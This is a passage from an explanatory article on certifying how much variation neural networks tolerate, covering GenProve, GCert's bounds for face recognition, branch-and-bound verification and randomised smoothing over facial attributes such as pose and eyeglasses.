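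Before each convolutional layer, GenProve checks for pieces to merge, but only in chains with more than 1,000 points. It goes along the chain, putting pieces into a box until it reaches one that is too long or has covered a set number of points. It then leaves the next piece as it is and starts a new box. In the main face experiment, a piece was at first considered too long if it was longer than the shortest 2% of pieces. If the program ran out of memory, it started again with a limit 1.5 times as high, which allowed more merging.

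At the last layer, GenProve adds up the weights. Let Aⱼ be the pieces and boxes, λⱼ their weights, and D the set of outputs that count as correct. The bounds on the tolerated fraction are

lower bound = sum of λⱼ over all j for which Aⱼ lies wholly inside D

upper bound = sum of λⱼ over all j for which Aⱼ has at least one point in D.

GenProve cuts straight pieces where they cross the decision boundary, so the model classifies each part either entirely correctly or entirely incorrectly. Any remaining gap between the two bounds comes from boxes that lie across the boundary. If the lower bound is 1, the model gives the correct answer along the entire segment, which is what the yes-or-no certificate guarantees.

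### A worked example

Mirman and colleagues demonstrate the method on pictures with two pixels, a and b. The generator turns the latent segment into a chain through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and the chain's four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The second piece is much shorter than the first but has the same weight, because the two come from equal shares of the latent segment.

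A ReLU layer comes next. The first and third pieces cross a = 0 at their midpoints, so each splits into two halves of weight 0.1.

| Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | unchanged | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) to (−1, 3) | (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (−1, 3) to (−1, 3.5) | (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (−1, 3.5) to (0, 4) | (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | unchanged | 0.1 |
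| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | unchanged | 0.4 |

GenProve merges the first five pieces, which are short and close together, into a box with a weight of 0.6, in which a runs from 0 to 1 and b from 2 to 4.5. It now stores four points, two for the box and two for the remaining piece, instead of seven.

The last layer computes two scores, s₁ = 0.5a + 0.5b and s₂ = a − 0.25b, and the answer is correct if s₁ is larger. Interval arithmetic shows that s₁ is at least 1 and s₂ is at most 0.5 within the box, so the answer is correct throughout the box, which contributes its full weight. The remaining piece starts with scores (2.75, −0.125), where the answer is correct, and ends with scores (2.75, 3), where it is wrong. Unless this piece is cut further, it counts towards the upper bound only, so the tolerated fraction lies between 0.6 and 1.

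Cutting this piece at the decision boundary makes the two bounds equal. Along the piece, s₁ stays at 2.75 while s₂ rises by 3.125 in total. The scores are equal once s₂ has risen by 2.875, which is 92% of the way. The correct part therefore has a weight of 0.92 × 0.4 = 0.368, and both bounds become 0.6 + 0.368 = 0.968.

The box did not loosen the bounds here because it lay entirely on one side of the boundary. If GenProve had merged all six pieces, the box would have stretched from 0 to 3.5 in a and from 2 to 4.5 in b. It would have contained both correct and wrong points, and the bounds would have been 0 and 1. The method therefore works best when it merges pieces far from the decision boundary, although it chooses them only by their length and position in the chain.

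### How fast is it on faces?

For a test on faces, Mirman and colleagues joined a generator with 74,128 neurons to their 40-attribute detector with 24,676. For each of 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching attributes, they drew a latent segment between the two photographs. They then computed the fraction of each segment over which the detector's answers stayed the same, averaged over the attributes. A method that ran out of memory or took more than 60 seconds was given the uninformative bounds of 0 and 1 on this fraction.

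GenProve took under 30 seconds and produced bounds that were less than 0.002 apart on average. A convex method was faster but proved nothing. Exact analysis often exhausted the graphics card's 12 gigabytes of memory, and random sampling often ran out of time. On smaller networks for handwritten digits, exact analysis finished but took more than twice as long as GenProve.

The test put sampling at a disadvantage. Mirman and colleagues required it to reach a width of 0.002, chosen to match GenProve's best result, and scored any run that missed this target as if it had produced no information. A sampler stopped after 60 seconds would still have given a usable, though less precise, estimate. Exact analysis would also have finished more often on a graphics card with more memory.

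### Proof or sampling?

Sampling picks random points on the latent segment, runs both networks on each, and counts the correct answers. Mirman and colleagues turned these counts into Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are standard confidence intervals for a proportion. At 99.99% confidence, this procedure misses the true fraction at most once in 10,000 uses on average. An agency that computed one interval for each of 10,000 travellers should therefore expect up to one to be wrong, without knowing which.

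The number of samples needed depends strongly on the true fraction. An interval of width 0.002 at this confidence takes about 5,000 samples if the network is correct on every sampled picture, and about 3.8 million if it is correct on half of them. In the second case, an interval ten times as wide needs a hundredth as many samples, or about 38,000. Sampling is therefore practical for a rough comparison of two models, and it also works with any network, piecewise linear or not.

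However, sampling cannot prove that a model tolerates the whole segment. Even if the model is correct at a million sampled points, it could fail on a short stretch between them. GenProve can prove that no such stretch exists. This matters most when an attacker can choose the input, since they need only one head angle at which the gate fails.

A proof guarantees its result only in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that rounding can shift a bend slightly, though they found the errors small. Such errors would barely affect a bound of 0.968, but a claim that no failure exists anywhere is more sensitive to them.

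Sampling can also be combined with proof. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues draw random inputs and use a certification tool to check the neighbourhood of each. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of input dimensions. A simpler calculation shows why this is possible. If a set of bad inputs has a probability of 1%, then 1,000 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, regardless of the number of dimensions. Blohm and colleagues need a stronger result that covers many possible sets at once, and their guarantee still holds only with high probability.

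### Bounds for random noise

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead gets a guaranteed fraction by adding random noise to one picture and bounding the probability that the classifier's answer stays the same. Existing certification tools can enclose the classifier's margin, the score of the original answer minus that of a rival, between two linear functions of the pixels. Wherever the lower function is positive, the margin is positive too, so the probability that the lower function is positive is a lower bound on the probability of an unchanged answer. This probability is much easier to compute for a linear function than for a network.

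Suppose the noise changes each pixel independently by at most ε, and is as likely to brighten it as to darken it. If the lower function has the coefficients A and a positive value μ at the original picture, then

P(answer unchanged) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²)).

A worst-case certificate requires μ to exceed ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, because every pixel might change in the most harmful direction at once. For a picture of 784 pixels with equal coefficients w, μ must exceed 784wε. If the guarantee only has to cover 99.99% of the noisy pictures, a μ of about 120wε is enough, because independent pixel changes mostly cancel out.

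The gains in practice were smaller because the linear functions fit the network less well as ε grows. With the better of two techniques for computing these functions, Weng and colleagues certified 79% more noise than a worst-case analysis on a small network for handwritten digits. On two large networks for colour photographs, the gains were 11% and 16%. The 99.99% is the share of noisy pictures for which the network's answer stays the same, though Weng and colleagues call it a "confidence level". For a Clopper-Pearson interval, 99.99% is the reliability of the procedure that produced the interval.

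PROVEN is poorly suited to a turning head because the pixels change together, not independently, and because linear bounds have to hold on a convex set, which includes the double exposure of the two end photographs. Mirman and colleagues argue that the lower bound for a latent segment would be zero, which may be slightly too strong. If the network gets the double exposure wrong, the lower linear function must be negative there, and therefore at one or both ends, but it could still be positive over part of the turn. Even then, PROVEN could not certify the whole turn in one step.

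### From lines to regions

Some questions involve more than one line, such as how often a model fails when several inputs vary independently. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute guaranteed bounds on the tolerated fraction of a whole region. Their method starts with a box that contains all the inputs and bounds the network's output on it. If the output is correct throughout the box, the method adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the fraction. If the output is wrong throughout, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. If it can't establish either, it splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half, usually starting with the boxes of highest probability.

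The procedure is easiest to follow with a single input. Take the invented gate with a safe fraction of 80%, which accepts a traveller from 0 to 24 degrees and from 28 to 36, out of a range of 40. If the method can settle every piece on which the gate's answer never changes, repeated halving gives these bounds:

| Width of the pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 50% | 100% |
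| 10° | 50% | 100% |
| 5° | 62.5% | 100% |
| 2.5° | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| 1.25° | 75% | 84.4% |

The bounds are valid at every stage, so the user can stop as soon as they are tight enough. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true fraction under mild conditions, for example that the score is exactly on the decision boundary for at most a negligible share of inputs. Their method also handles many smooth networks, because it needs only valid bounds on the output and does not require the network to be piecewise linear.

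On one of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Boetius and colleagues measured how often the network breaks a safety rule. After ten seconds they had proved that the rate lies between 0.17% and 2.92%, and after an hour between 1.12% and 1.75%. An earlier exact method took almost nine hours to compute the rate as 1.43%. A sampling method took 65 seconds to produce an upper limit of 3.61%, which was looser than the limit proved after ten seconds and held with only 99.9% confidence. This was one of the better cases for the proof method, which gave a tighter limit in less time than sampling in 13 of 36 such comparisons.

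The main obstacle is the number of inputs. Undecided boxes gather along the decision boundary, which generally has one dimension fewer than the region itself. If a method cuts each input range into 32 parts, a boundary that crosses the region once passes through roughly 32 boxes for two inputs, a million for five and 34 billion for eight. Choosing the cuts well reduces these numbers, but they still grow steeply as inputs are added. On networks that predict income from census data, the method finished seven inputs in under 30 minutes but did not finish eight within an hour. Network size had little effect on these times, although the larger networks in that test may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

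Boetius and colleagues suggest dividing the problem by the state of individual neurons, as the leading yes-or-no tools do, instead of by input ranges. The resulting regions have slanted sides, so their probabilities take a lot of computation. The 2026 hull-generation method of Li, Chen and colleagues is a more recent attempt at the same problem.

The face generators that Mirman and colleagues tested have 32 or 64 latent numbers, while branch and bound could not finish within an hour with eight inputs. A single head turn can be described by one input, the position α along the latent segment, and branch and bound would cut the range of α into intervals, as in the gate example. Because the method of Boetius and colleagues allows multiplication and division in the final decision, it could in principle handle cosine similarity, which GenProve's straight pieces cannot represent. Its speed would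 depend on how short the intervals must be to give tight enough bounds through a large generator, and their experiments did not include generators.

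## What do the bounds say about face recognition models?

The main guaranteed bounds for a face recognition model come from the 2023 paper on GCert. Yuan and colleagues used GCert to represent each change to a face as a line segment in latent space, and GenProve to bound the fraction of the segment where the model's answer stays the same. The model tolerated nearly all of the tested changes in head orientation, but only about two thirds of the changes to the eyes.

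### Four changes to a face

The model is a neural network that takes two photographs as a single input and outputs the probability that they show the same person. A probability above 0.5 counts as a match. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, at 64 by 64 pixels. They transformed only one photograph in each pair.

| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound | Undecided |
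|---|---|---|---|
| Head orientation | 97.6% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% | 3.1% |
| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| Eyes (closing them or adding glasses) | 60.3% | 69.7% | 9.4% |

This design avoids cosine similarity, which GenProve cannot handle. Networks of this kind usually compute a score s and convert it to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when s is positive, so GenProve only has to find where s is positive along the segment.

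In the bottom row, each segment starts at the unchanged face and ends at the largest change to the eyes. On average over the pairs, the network keeps its original answer on at least 60.3% of the segment and gives the opposite answer on at least 30.3%. The remaining 9.4% is in boxes that cross the decision boundary, where GenProve cannot determine the network's answer.

The upper bounds also give a minimum number of pairs that fail. A pair can fail on at most its whole segment, so an average failure of at least 30.3% means that at least 31 of the 100 pairs fail somewhere. By the same reasoning, at least five pairs fail for nose size and at least two for hair colour. For head orientation, we cannot tell from the rounded figures whether any pair fails.

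The average does not show how the failures are distributed. If the average were 65%, 35 pairs might fail at the slightest squint while the others never fail, or every pair might fail over the last 35% of the change. The first would be a serious problem for some travellers, while the second would affect everyone, but only when their eyes are nearly shut. The average can also be high when few of the proofs are complete. Hanspal and Lomuscio report that in an earlier test on similar segments, GenProve proved full stability for only 23.8% of queries.

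For these 100 pairs and the chosen ranges, the bounds prove that the network tolerated a larger fraction of the orientation change than of the nose size change, because the lower bound for orientation (97.6%) is above the upper bound for nose size (95.2%). They also prove that it tolerated the eye changes least. They do not show whether hair colour ranks above or below orientation or nose size, because its interval overlaps both of theirs.

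The gaps between the bounds are at least ten times as wide as the average gap Mirman and colleagues got with GenProve on attribute detectors, which was under 0.2 percentage points. The gaps here may be wider because larger networks forced the program to merge more pieces into boxes. Failed runs could also contribute. Mirman and colleagues gave such runs the bounds 0 and 1, and if Yuan and colleagues did the same, two failed runs would explain most of the gap for head orientation. According to the instructions for the GCert code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, a single setting turns merging off. The two bounds would then be equal if the computer had enough memory to finish.

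### Why are the eyes the weak point?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that changing a small region of the face can have a large effect because it may alter key attributes. On this view, the network relies heavily on the eyes to tell people apart, so it loses important information when the eyes are closed or covered by glasses.

The bounds are also compatible with other explanations. The eye segments may contain larger changes than the others. The training data may have included too few closed eyes and glasses. Or the generator may have changed the shape of the eyes so much that the picture no longer shows the same person, in which case a different output would be correct.

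Researchers who attack face recognition models have the same difficulty. *StyleAT* (2026) describes an attack that changes a face by moving its latent vector up to a set distance, which must be large enough to fool the model but small enough to preserve the person's identity. To keep the starting face accurate, the attack first looks for a latent vector that reproduces the photograph almost exactly, then adjusts the generator to that person.

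Several tests could separate the explanations:

- People who know the celebrities, or an independent recognition model, could judge whether the face at the far end of each segment still shows the same person.
- Photographers could take real pictures of the same people with open eyes, closed eyes and glasses. If the network fails on these too, the generator is not the only cause.
- Engineers could retrain the network with many more closed eyes and glasses, then compute the bounds again. A large improvement would suggest that the training data were the main problem.
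- They could also cover the eyes and, separately, an equally large patch of cheek or forehead. If the network relies on the eyes, covering them should do much more damage.

Reporting closed eyes and glasses separately would help, because they pose different problems for a border gate. A traveller can open their eyes for a second photograph, but may not think to take off their glasses.

It is also unclear how complete the glasses were. GCert tries to confine the change to an eye region that users mark by hand. The *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* gives an example for larger portraits, of 256 by 256 pixels, where this region is a rectangle 115 pixels wide and 20 high. The centres of the eyes are 64 pixels apart, and an adult's pupils are on average about 64 millimetres apart, so each pixel covers about a millimetre. The rectangle would therefore be only about 2 centimetres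 high on a real face, less than most spectacle lenses. If the celebrity experiment used a similar region, its "glasses" may have been little more than a dark band across the eyes.

### Comparing different kinds of change

In a second face experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared geometric, stylised and perceptual-level changes on a ResNet, a common type of deep network with connections that skip layers. They divided the perceptual-level changes into global ones, which affect the whole face, and local ones, which affect a single region such as the eyes.

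To put the changes on one scale, they matched the average pixel difference between the original and the transformed picture. For pictures x and x′ with n pixel values each, this is

d(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

The researchers concluded that, at equal difference, geometric changes were not a major concern. Artistic styles and weather filters such as fog did more damage, which the researchers link to "texture bias", the tendency of neural networks to rely on surface texture more than on shape. Local changes were also effective at altering the network's answer.

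Matching the pixel difference rules out the explanation that some changes did more damage only because they altered the pixel values more overall. But it does not make the changes equally large in ways that matter for recognising a person. The eye rectangle in the code example covers 3.5% of the picture, so turning all of it from black to white gives the same average difference as brightening every pixel by 3.5% of the full range. Changing the rectangle hides the eyes completely, while a person would hardly notice the brightening.

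Pixel difference is also a poor measure of geometric changes. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel reverses every pixel and produces the largest possible difference, although the pattern looks the same. On a face, a small rotation can alter many pixels along the edges of the hair, eyes and mouth. The experiment compared changes at equal pixel difference, so it may have compared a slight tilt of the picture with a drastic change to the eyes.

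For a border gate, it would be more useful to set each range by what travellers do, such as tilting the head by up to 15 degrees or closing the eyes completely, because the results would show which behaviour causes the most failures. Average pixel difference is more useful for comparing two models on the same change, because both are tested on the same pictures.

Training may also explain why geometric changes did little damage. In separate tests, Yuan and colleagues found that networks tolerated these changes better when they had convolutional layers, had more layers or were trained on transformed images. One ResNet's low sensitivity to rotation may therefore not carry over to a network with a different design or training set.

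### Earlier results on facial attributes

Mirman and colleagues had already computed much tighter bounds in 2020, but for a detector of facial attributes rather than a face recognition model. Their head-turn result comes from a single face and its mirror image. They ran the test with four generators, and at least 32 of the 40 attributes were stable along the whole segment each time, with 32 the lowest count. For each of the remaining attributes, the detector's answer changed somewhere along the segment, so the failures were not due to loose bounds.

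They also added a moustache to one face. From 80,000 training photographs, they computed a latent vector m that represents the difference between faces with and without a moustache. They certified the segment from the face's latent vector e to e + 2m. The detector's predictions for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", provably stayed the same along the whole segment.

For "no beard", one of the attributes that changed, the detector's output stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. If the output changed only once, it did so after a step of about 1.67 times the vector m, which is the typical difference between a face with a moustache and one without. The detector may have misclassified a heavy moustache as a beard. But many men with moustaches also have beards, so adding m may have added some beard, in which case the change in output would be correct.

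The interval is narrow, but it applies only to this face, this generator and this detector. It doesn't show how much the fraction varies between people. GCert's bounds for the eyes are more than a thousand times as wide, but they average over 100 pairs and apply directly to face comparison.

### From 100 celebrity pairs to a border gate

The published figures give no range in degrees for head orientation, although the tolerated fraction depends strongly on where the segment ends. If a gate accepts a traveller only up to 24 degrees, its tolerated fraction is 96% for a range of 25 degrees but 60% for a range of 40. The difference between the orientation and eye results could therefore be partly due to the choice of ranges.

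The figures also do not separate same-person pairs, where a changed answer shuts out a legitimate traveller, from different-person pairs, where it admits an impostor. A useless network that always answers "different" would score 100% on every row, because its answer never changes.

If half the pairs showed the same person, and the network tolerated every eye change in the other half, an overall average of 65% would mean that it tolerated only 30% of the changes in same-person pairs. The average could plausibly overstate tolerance for same-person pairs in this way, because closing the eyes in one photograph will often make it less similar to another photograph of the same person.

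The bounds hold for the 100 tested pairs, but another 100 pairs would give different averages. If the pairs were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval that allows for the largest possible variation between pairs would run from about 51% to 79% for the eyes. The lower end for nose size would be about 84%, so the weakness around the eyes is probably not due to chance. For head orientation, the main concern is rare failures. Even if all 100 pairs tolerated the entire turn, as many as 3% of pairs in the wider population might not, because at that rate a random sample of 100 would contain no failures about 5% of the time.

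The tested network also differs from the embedding models that border agencies normally use. An embedding model processes each photograph only once, while the tested network takes two photographs together and has to run again for every pair. Searching a collection of 12 million people would take 12 million runs. The bounds for this network may be a poor guide to the tolerance of an embedding model, even if both train on the same faces.

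The threshold of 0.5 does not correspond to a fixed false match rate either, and operators may change their thresholds over time. In *How Far is Too Far*, Viotto, Samonek and colleagues (2026) propose a method for updating the threshold of a deployed system. Distances between embeddings tend to form one peak for matching pairs and another for non-matching pairs, and the method places the threshold at the lowest point between them. It needs no labelled pairs and reached an average accuracy of 94%.

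Changing the threshold changes the tolerated fraction, but the new fraction would be easy to compute for the network in the GCert experiment. With the usual formula for the probability, a threshold t corresponds to a score of ln(t / (1 − t)), so raising t from 0.5 to 0.99 moves the boundary from 0 to about 4.6. GenProve's final pieces and boxes do not depend on this boundary, so if the program saved them, it could count their weights again for any threshold without another pass through the networks. A stricter threshold would reduce the tolerated fraction for same-person pairs that start as matches and increase it for different-person pairs that start as non-matches.

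Even a certificate for the deployed network might not hold on the deployed computer. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that respond to the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic. These networks misled every certification tool they tested, including those with a proof of soundness. An ordinary network is unlikely to behave this way, but a dishonest supplier could exploit the weakness to obtain a favourable certificate.

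### Have later studies certified other face models?

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have published guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the tolerated fraction for a face recognition model. The closest alternative, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022), predates GCert and combines attacks in latent space with a different kind of certificate.

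More recent research has developed parts of the approach for other purposes, such as Parameshwaran and Wang's work on vehicle controllers. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) uses randomised smoothing in latent space to certify classifiers of bird photographs, and reports a certified radius rather than a tolerated fraction. *StyleAT* studies face recognition and offers an attack and a training method to resist that attack, but no certificate.

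## What can be certified when several attributes change at once?

A traveller can turn their head, smile and put on glasses at once. A latent segment covers only one path of change, and the GCert bounds treat head orientation and the eyes separately. A model that recognises a face after each change alone may still fail when the changes occur together.

Covering every mixture of five changes means covering a five-dimensional region. Random sampling handles this more easily than dividing the region into small boxes, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and applies to an averaged version of the model rather than the model itself.

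### Five attributes with a shared budget

In 2023, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, applied this idea to faces from StyleGAN, a generator known for its realistic portraits. Its latent vectors have 512 numbers. An existing tool, InterFaceGAN, supplies one direction in latent space for each of five attributes: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. The altered face is

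x′ = G(w + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + … + δ₅v₅),

where w is the latent vector of the original face, each v is a direction of length 1, and each δ is the amount of change in that direction.

Each attribute has a budget, the largest change that should still leave the same person in the picture. The budgets, in units of latent space rather than degrees or years, are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. Pérez and colleagues chose them by looking at many generated faces, so the claim that these changes preserve identity rests on their judgement.

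When several attributes change together, they share the budget:

(δ_pose/0.5)² + (δ_age/0.5)² + (δ_gender/0.2)² + (δ_smile/0.8)² + (δ_glasses/0.5)² ≤ 1

The changes that satisfy this condition form an ellipsoid. A pose change of 0.5 uses the whole allowance, so the person cannot also smile. A pose change of 0.25 and a glasses change of 0.25 each use a quarter of the allowance, leaving half. If all five attributes change in the same proportion, each can reach only 45% of the maximum it could reach alone. The region therefore excludes a traveller who makes the full turn and also puts on glasses, because those two changes together use twice the allowance.

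### What attacks find in this region

Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 faces, each representing a different person, and attacked 5,000 of them. Their main attack starts from a random point in the ellipsoid and repeatedly takes a small step that makes the model less likely to recognise the face. If a step leaves the ellipsoid, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside. It takes ten steps from each of ten random starting points. The attack succeeds if the model matches the altered face to one of the other people.

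Pérez and colleagues attacked three widely used models: ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet, one trained on the CASIA-WebFace dataset and the other on VGGFace2. In the appendix to their preprint, they also let the attack change only one attribute at a time. The table gives the percentage of faces that each model still recognised.

| Attributes attacked | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
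|---|---|---|---|
| Pose only | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Age only | 98.9 | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| Gender only | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Smile only | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Eyeglasses only | 95.6 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| All five together | 84.9 | 76.9 | 71.0 |

For ArcFace, the combined attack in the last row succeeded on 15.1% of faces, while the failures in the five single-attribute rows add up to 6.2%. So for at least 8.9% of faces, the attack found a failure only by changing several attributes at once. The same calculation gives about 5% for each FaceNet model.

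Eyeglasses did the most damage of any single attribute. Pérez and colleagues also found that, for all three models, the combined attack used more of its budget on eyeglasses than on any other attribute. This agrees with the weakness around the eyes in the GCert results, but the budgets influence the ranking. A change of 0.5 can make glasses appear or disappear completely, while a pose change of 0.5 may be a modest turn. The ranking also depends on the attack. A second attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model and may leave the ellipsoid, relied most on gender for ArcFace and one of the FaceNet models.

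Accuracy under attack also depends on the number of people enrolled. When Pérez and colleagues increased that number from 5,000 to 1 million and attacked the same faces, accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%. A larger collection contains more people who resemble the altered face. This is a greater concern for systems that search a collection than for a gate that compares a traveller with a single passport.

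The second attack also shows that failing to find failures in a region is weak evidence that none exist. It fooled ArcFace on all 5,000 faces, but only three of the altered faces lay inside the ellipsoid. Judged by that attack alone, ArcFace would seem almost perfect in this region, but the first attack found 753 failures there.

### How random changes give a guarantee

Randomised smoothing replaces the model with an averaged one. Suppose for now that only the pose changes. The averaged model draws a random pose change from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, generates the face with that change, and runs the original model on it to get a name. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent name. Let p_A be the share of runs that give this name and p_B the share that give the second most frequent name.

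If the traveller turns their head before the random changes are added, the centre of the bell curve moves. After a small move, the new curve still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the votes cannot change much.

The worst case is a model that names the right person at every pose up to some cutoff and someone else beyond it, because moving towards the cutoff then costs the winner as many votes as possible. If the winner has 90% of the votes, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. After a move of length R, the two shares satisfy

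winner's share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ)

runner-up's share ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. The winner is certain to stay ahead until the two bounds meet, which gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. At that distance, both bounds are exactly 50%.

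The formula is the same for five attributes because only the part of the noise in the direction of the change can affect the result. The certified region is then a five-dimensional ball. A radius of 0.64 more than covers the individual budgets for pose, age, gender and eyeglasses, but only 80% of the budget for a smile. The ball needs a radius of 0.8 to contain the whole ellipsoid.

A ball is a poor fit for such unequal budgets, since it extends more than three times as far as necessary in the gender direction and still falls short for smiles. The noise can instead have a different standard deviation for each attribute, σ₁ to σ₅. The guarantee then covers every change that satisfies

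√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ₅/σ₅)² ) ≤ ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the noise's standard deviation for each attribute equals that attribute's budget, the certified region has the same shape as the ellipsoid. With vote shares of 90% and 10%, the right-hand side is 1.28, so the certified region extends 28% beyond the ellipsoid in every direction. Shares of 84% and 16% would be just enough to cover the ellipsoid, whereas equal noise with σ = 0.5 requires about 95% and 5%.

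No one can compute the vote shares exactly, so a statistical test estimates them. Pérez and colleagues used 100 random faces to find the likely winner and another 10,000 to set a lower limit on its share, with a 0.1% chance of error. The result applies when the system chooses from a fixed list of enrolled people, but comparing two strangers requires a method that averages embeddings.

### Certified radii for three models

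Pérez and colleagues certified 500 faces for each model at several noise levels and combined the best results. For unequal noise, where the certified region is an ellipsoid, they reported the radius of a ball with the same volume.

By this measure, the ellipsoid of permitted changes has a size of 0.46, the fifth root of the product of the five budgets. The table compares the average certificates with the size required to cover that ellipsoid under each type of noise.

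| Model | Average radius, equal noise | Share of the 0.8 needed | Average size, unequal noise | Share of the 0.46 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.67 | 84% | 0.56 | 122% |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 0.58 | 73% | 0.49 | 107% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 0.53 | 66% | 0.44 | 96% |

Pérez and colleagues note that unequal noise gave smaller certificates and suggest that they may have chosen the noise's shape badly. But these certificates have a more useful shape because, on average, they come closer to covering the permitted changes. For two of the models, the average certificate exceeds the required size.

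The averages do not show how many faces have a certificate for the whole ellipsoid, because a few very large certificates can raise the average while many faces have small ones or none. Pérez and colleagues describe the share of faces with a certificate for the whole ellipsoid as "remarkably low". They also combined results from several noise levels, so there may be no single averaged model that has all these certificates.

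### Does a failed certificate reveal a weakness?

Pérez and colleagues conclude from the low share of certified faces that "certification demonstrates these models can be fooled by stronger attacks". This does not follow, because a failed certificate does not produce a face that the model gets wrong. Certification may have failed because the votes were too close or there were too few samples.

The noise levels make this a serious problem. Even if all 10,000 random faces receive the same answer, the statistical test can establish only that p_A is at least 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Pérez and colleagues tried equal noise with σ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At 0.25, the largest possible radius is just under the 0.8 needed, so only the three highest levels could certify the whole ellipsoid. But at σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the random faces lie inside the ellipsoid. To be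 certified, the model would have to recognise the person in random faces, most of which exceed the budgets for preserving identity.

If the budgets are right, an ideal model would recognise the person in every face inside the ellipsoid and name someone else for every face outside it. No attack inside the ellipsoid could succeed against this model. At σ = 0.5, however, the right person would receive only 2% of the votes, so the certificate would fail. At σ = 0.1, about 94% of the random faces would lie inside the ellipsoid, but the certified radius would be only about 0.15. No face would therefore be certified for the full region, even though the model has no weakness there.

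The certificates also apply to the averaged models, whereas the attacks targeted the original ones. A 90% vote for the right person means the original model got one random face in ten wrong, and some of those errors may be on faces close to the starting one. These results therefore guarantee nothing for a gate that runs ArcFace once per photograph. To use the averaged model, the gate would have to find a latent vector for each traveller's photograph, then generate and check thousands of faces.

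The attacks are better evidence of real weaknesses, since they found failures for 15% to 29% of faces. Some of these failures may come from flaws in the generator, because Pérez and colleagues report visible defects in some of the altered faces and say that altered children's faces often fail to preserve identity. A stronger attack could find more failures, but in a separate test on ArcFace, doubling both the number of steps and the number of restarts only lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.0%.

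### Attacking the averaged model

A fairer comparison is to attack the same averaged model that the certificates apply to. Li, Weber and colleagues did this in *TSS* (2021) for changes to two-dimensional images, such as blurring, brightening and rotation.

Some of these changes are easy to smooth because they add up. Brightening a picture by 10 units and then by 20 is the same as brightening it by 30. The averaged model can therefore average predictions over random amounts of brightening, and the certificate directly gives the amount of brightening the model tolerates.

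Rotation does not add up so neatly. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30, because the software has to interpolate each time. TSS gets around this in three steps:

1. It rotates the picture to many closely spaced angles and adds random pixel noise to each version. The votes give a certified radius for each version, measured as a distance between pictures.
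2. It computes an upper limit on how far any rotation in between can be from the nearest of these versions. Like DeepG, it uses a bound on how fast the pixels can change with the angle.
3. If this distance is smaller than the smallest certified radius, and the averaged model gives the same answer for all the versions, the guarantee covers every angle in the range.

On ImageNet, TSS certified correct answers for 30.4% of pictures under rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, the first non-trivial guarantee against rotation by an arbitrary attacker on such large pictures. The strongest attacks on the same averaged model left 37.8% of answers correct, so the true figure for the tested pictures should lie between these two percentages, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates. The published results for ArcFace and FaceNet do not give such a range because the attacks and certificates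 concern different models.

An ordinary network answered 37.0% correctly under the rotation attacks, almost the same as the averaged model. Averaging thus made a guarantee possible but hardly improved resistance to these attacks. The benefit was much larger for brightness changes of up to 40%, where the ordinary network fell to 18.4% under attack, while TSS certified 70.0%.

TSS can also certify combinations of changes. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% to the rotations lowered the certified share on ImageNet from 30.4% to 26.8%. For a combination of blur, shift, brightness and contrast, each within a smaller range, the certified share was 32.8%. Li and colleagues trained their networks on randomly altered pictures, which makes the votes more consistent. Pérez and colleagues used existing face recognition models without retraining them, which may be another reason for their low share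 of certified faces.

### Taking the directions from similar photographs

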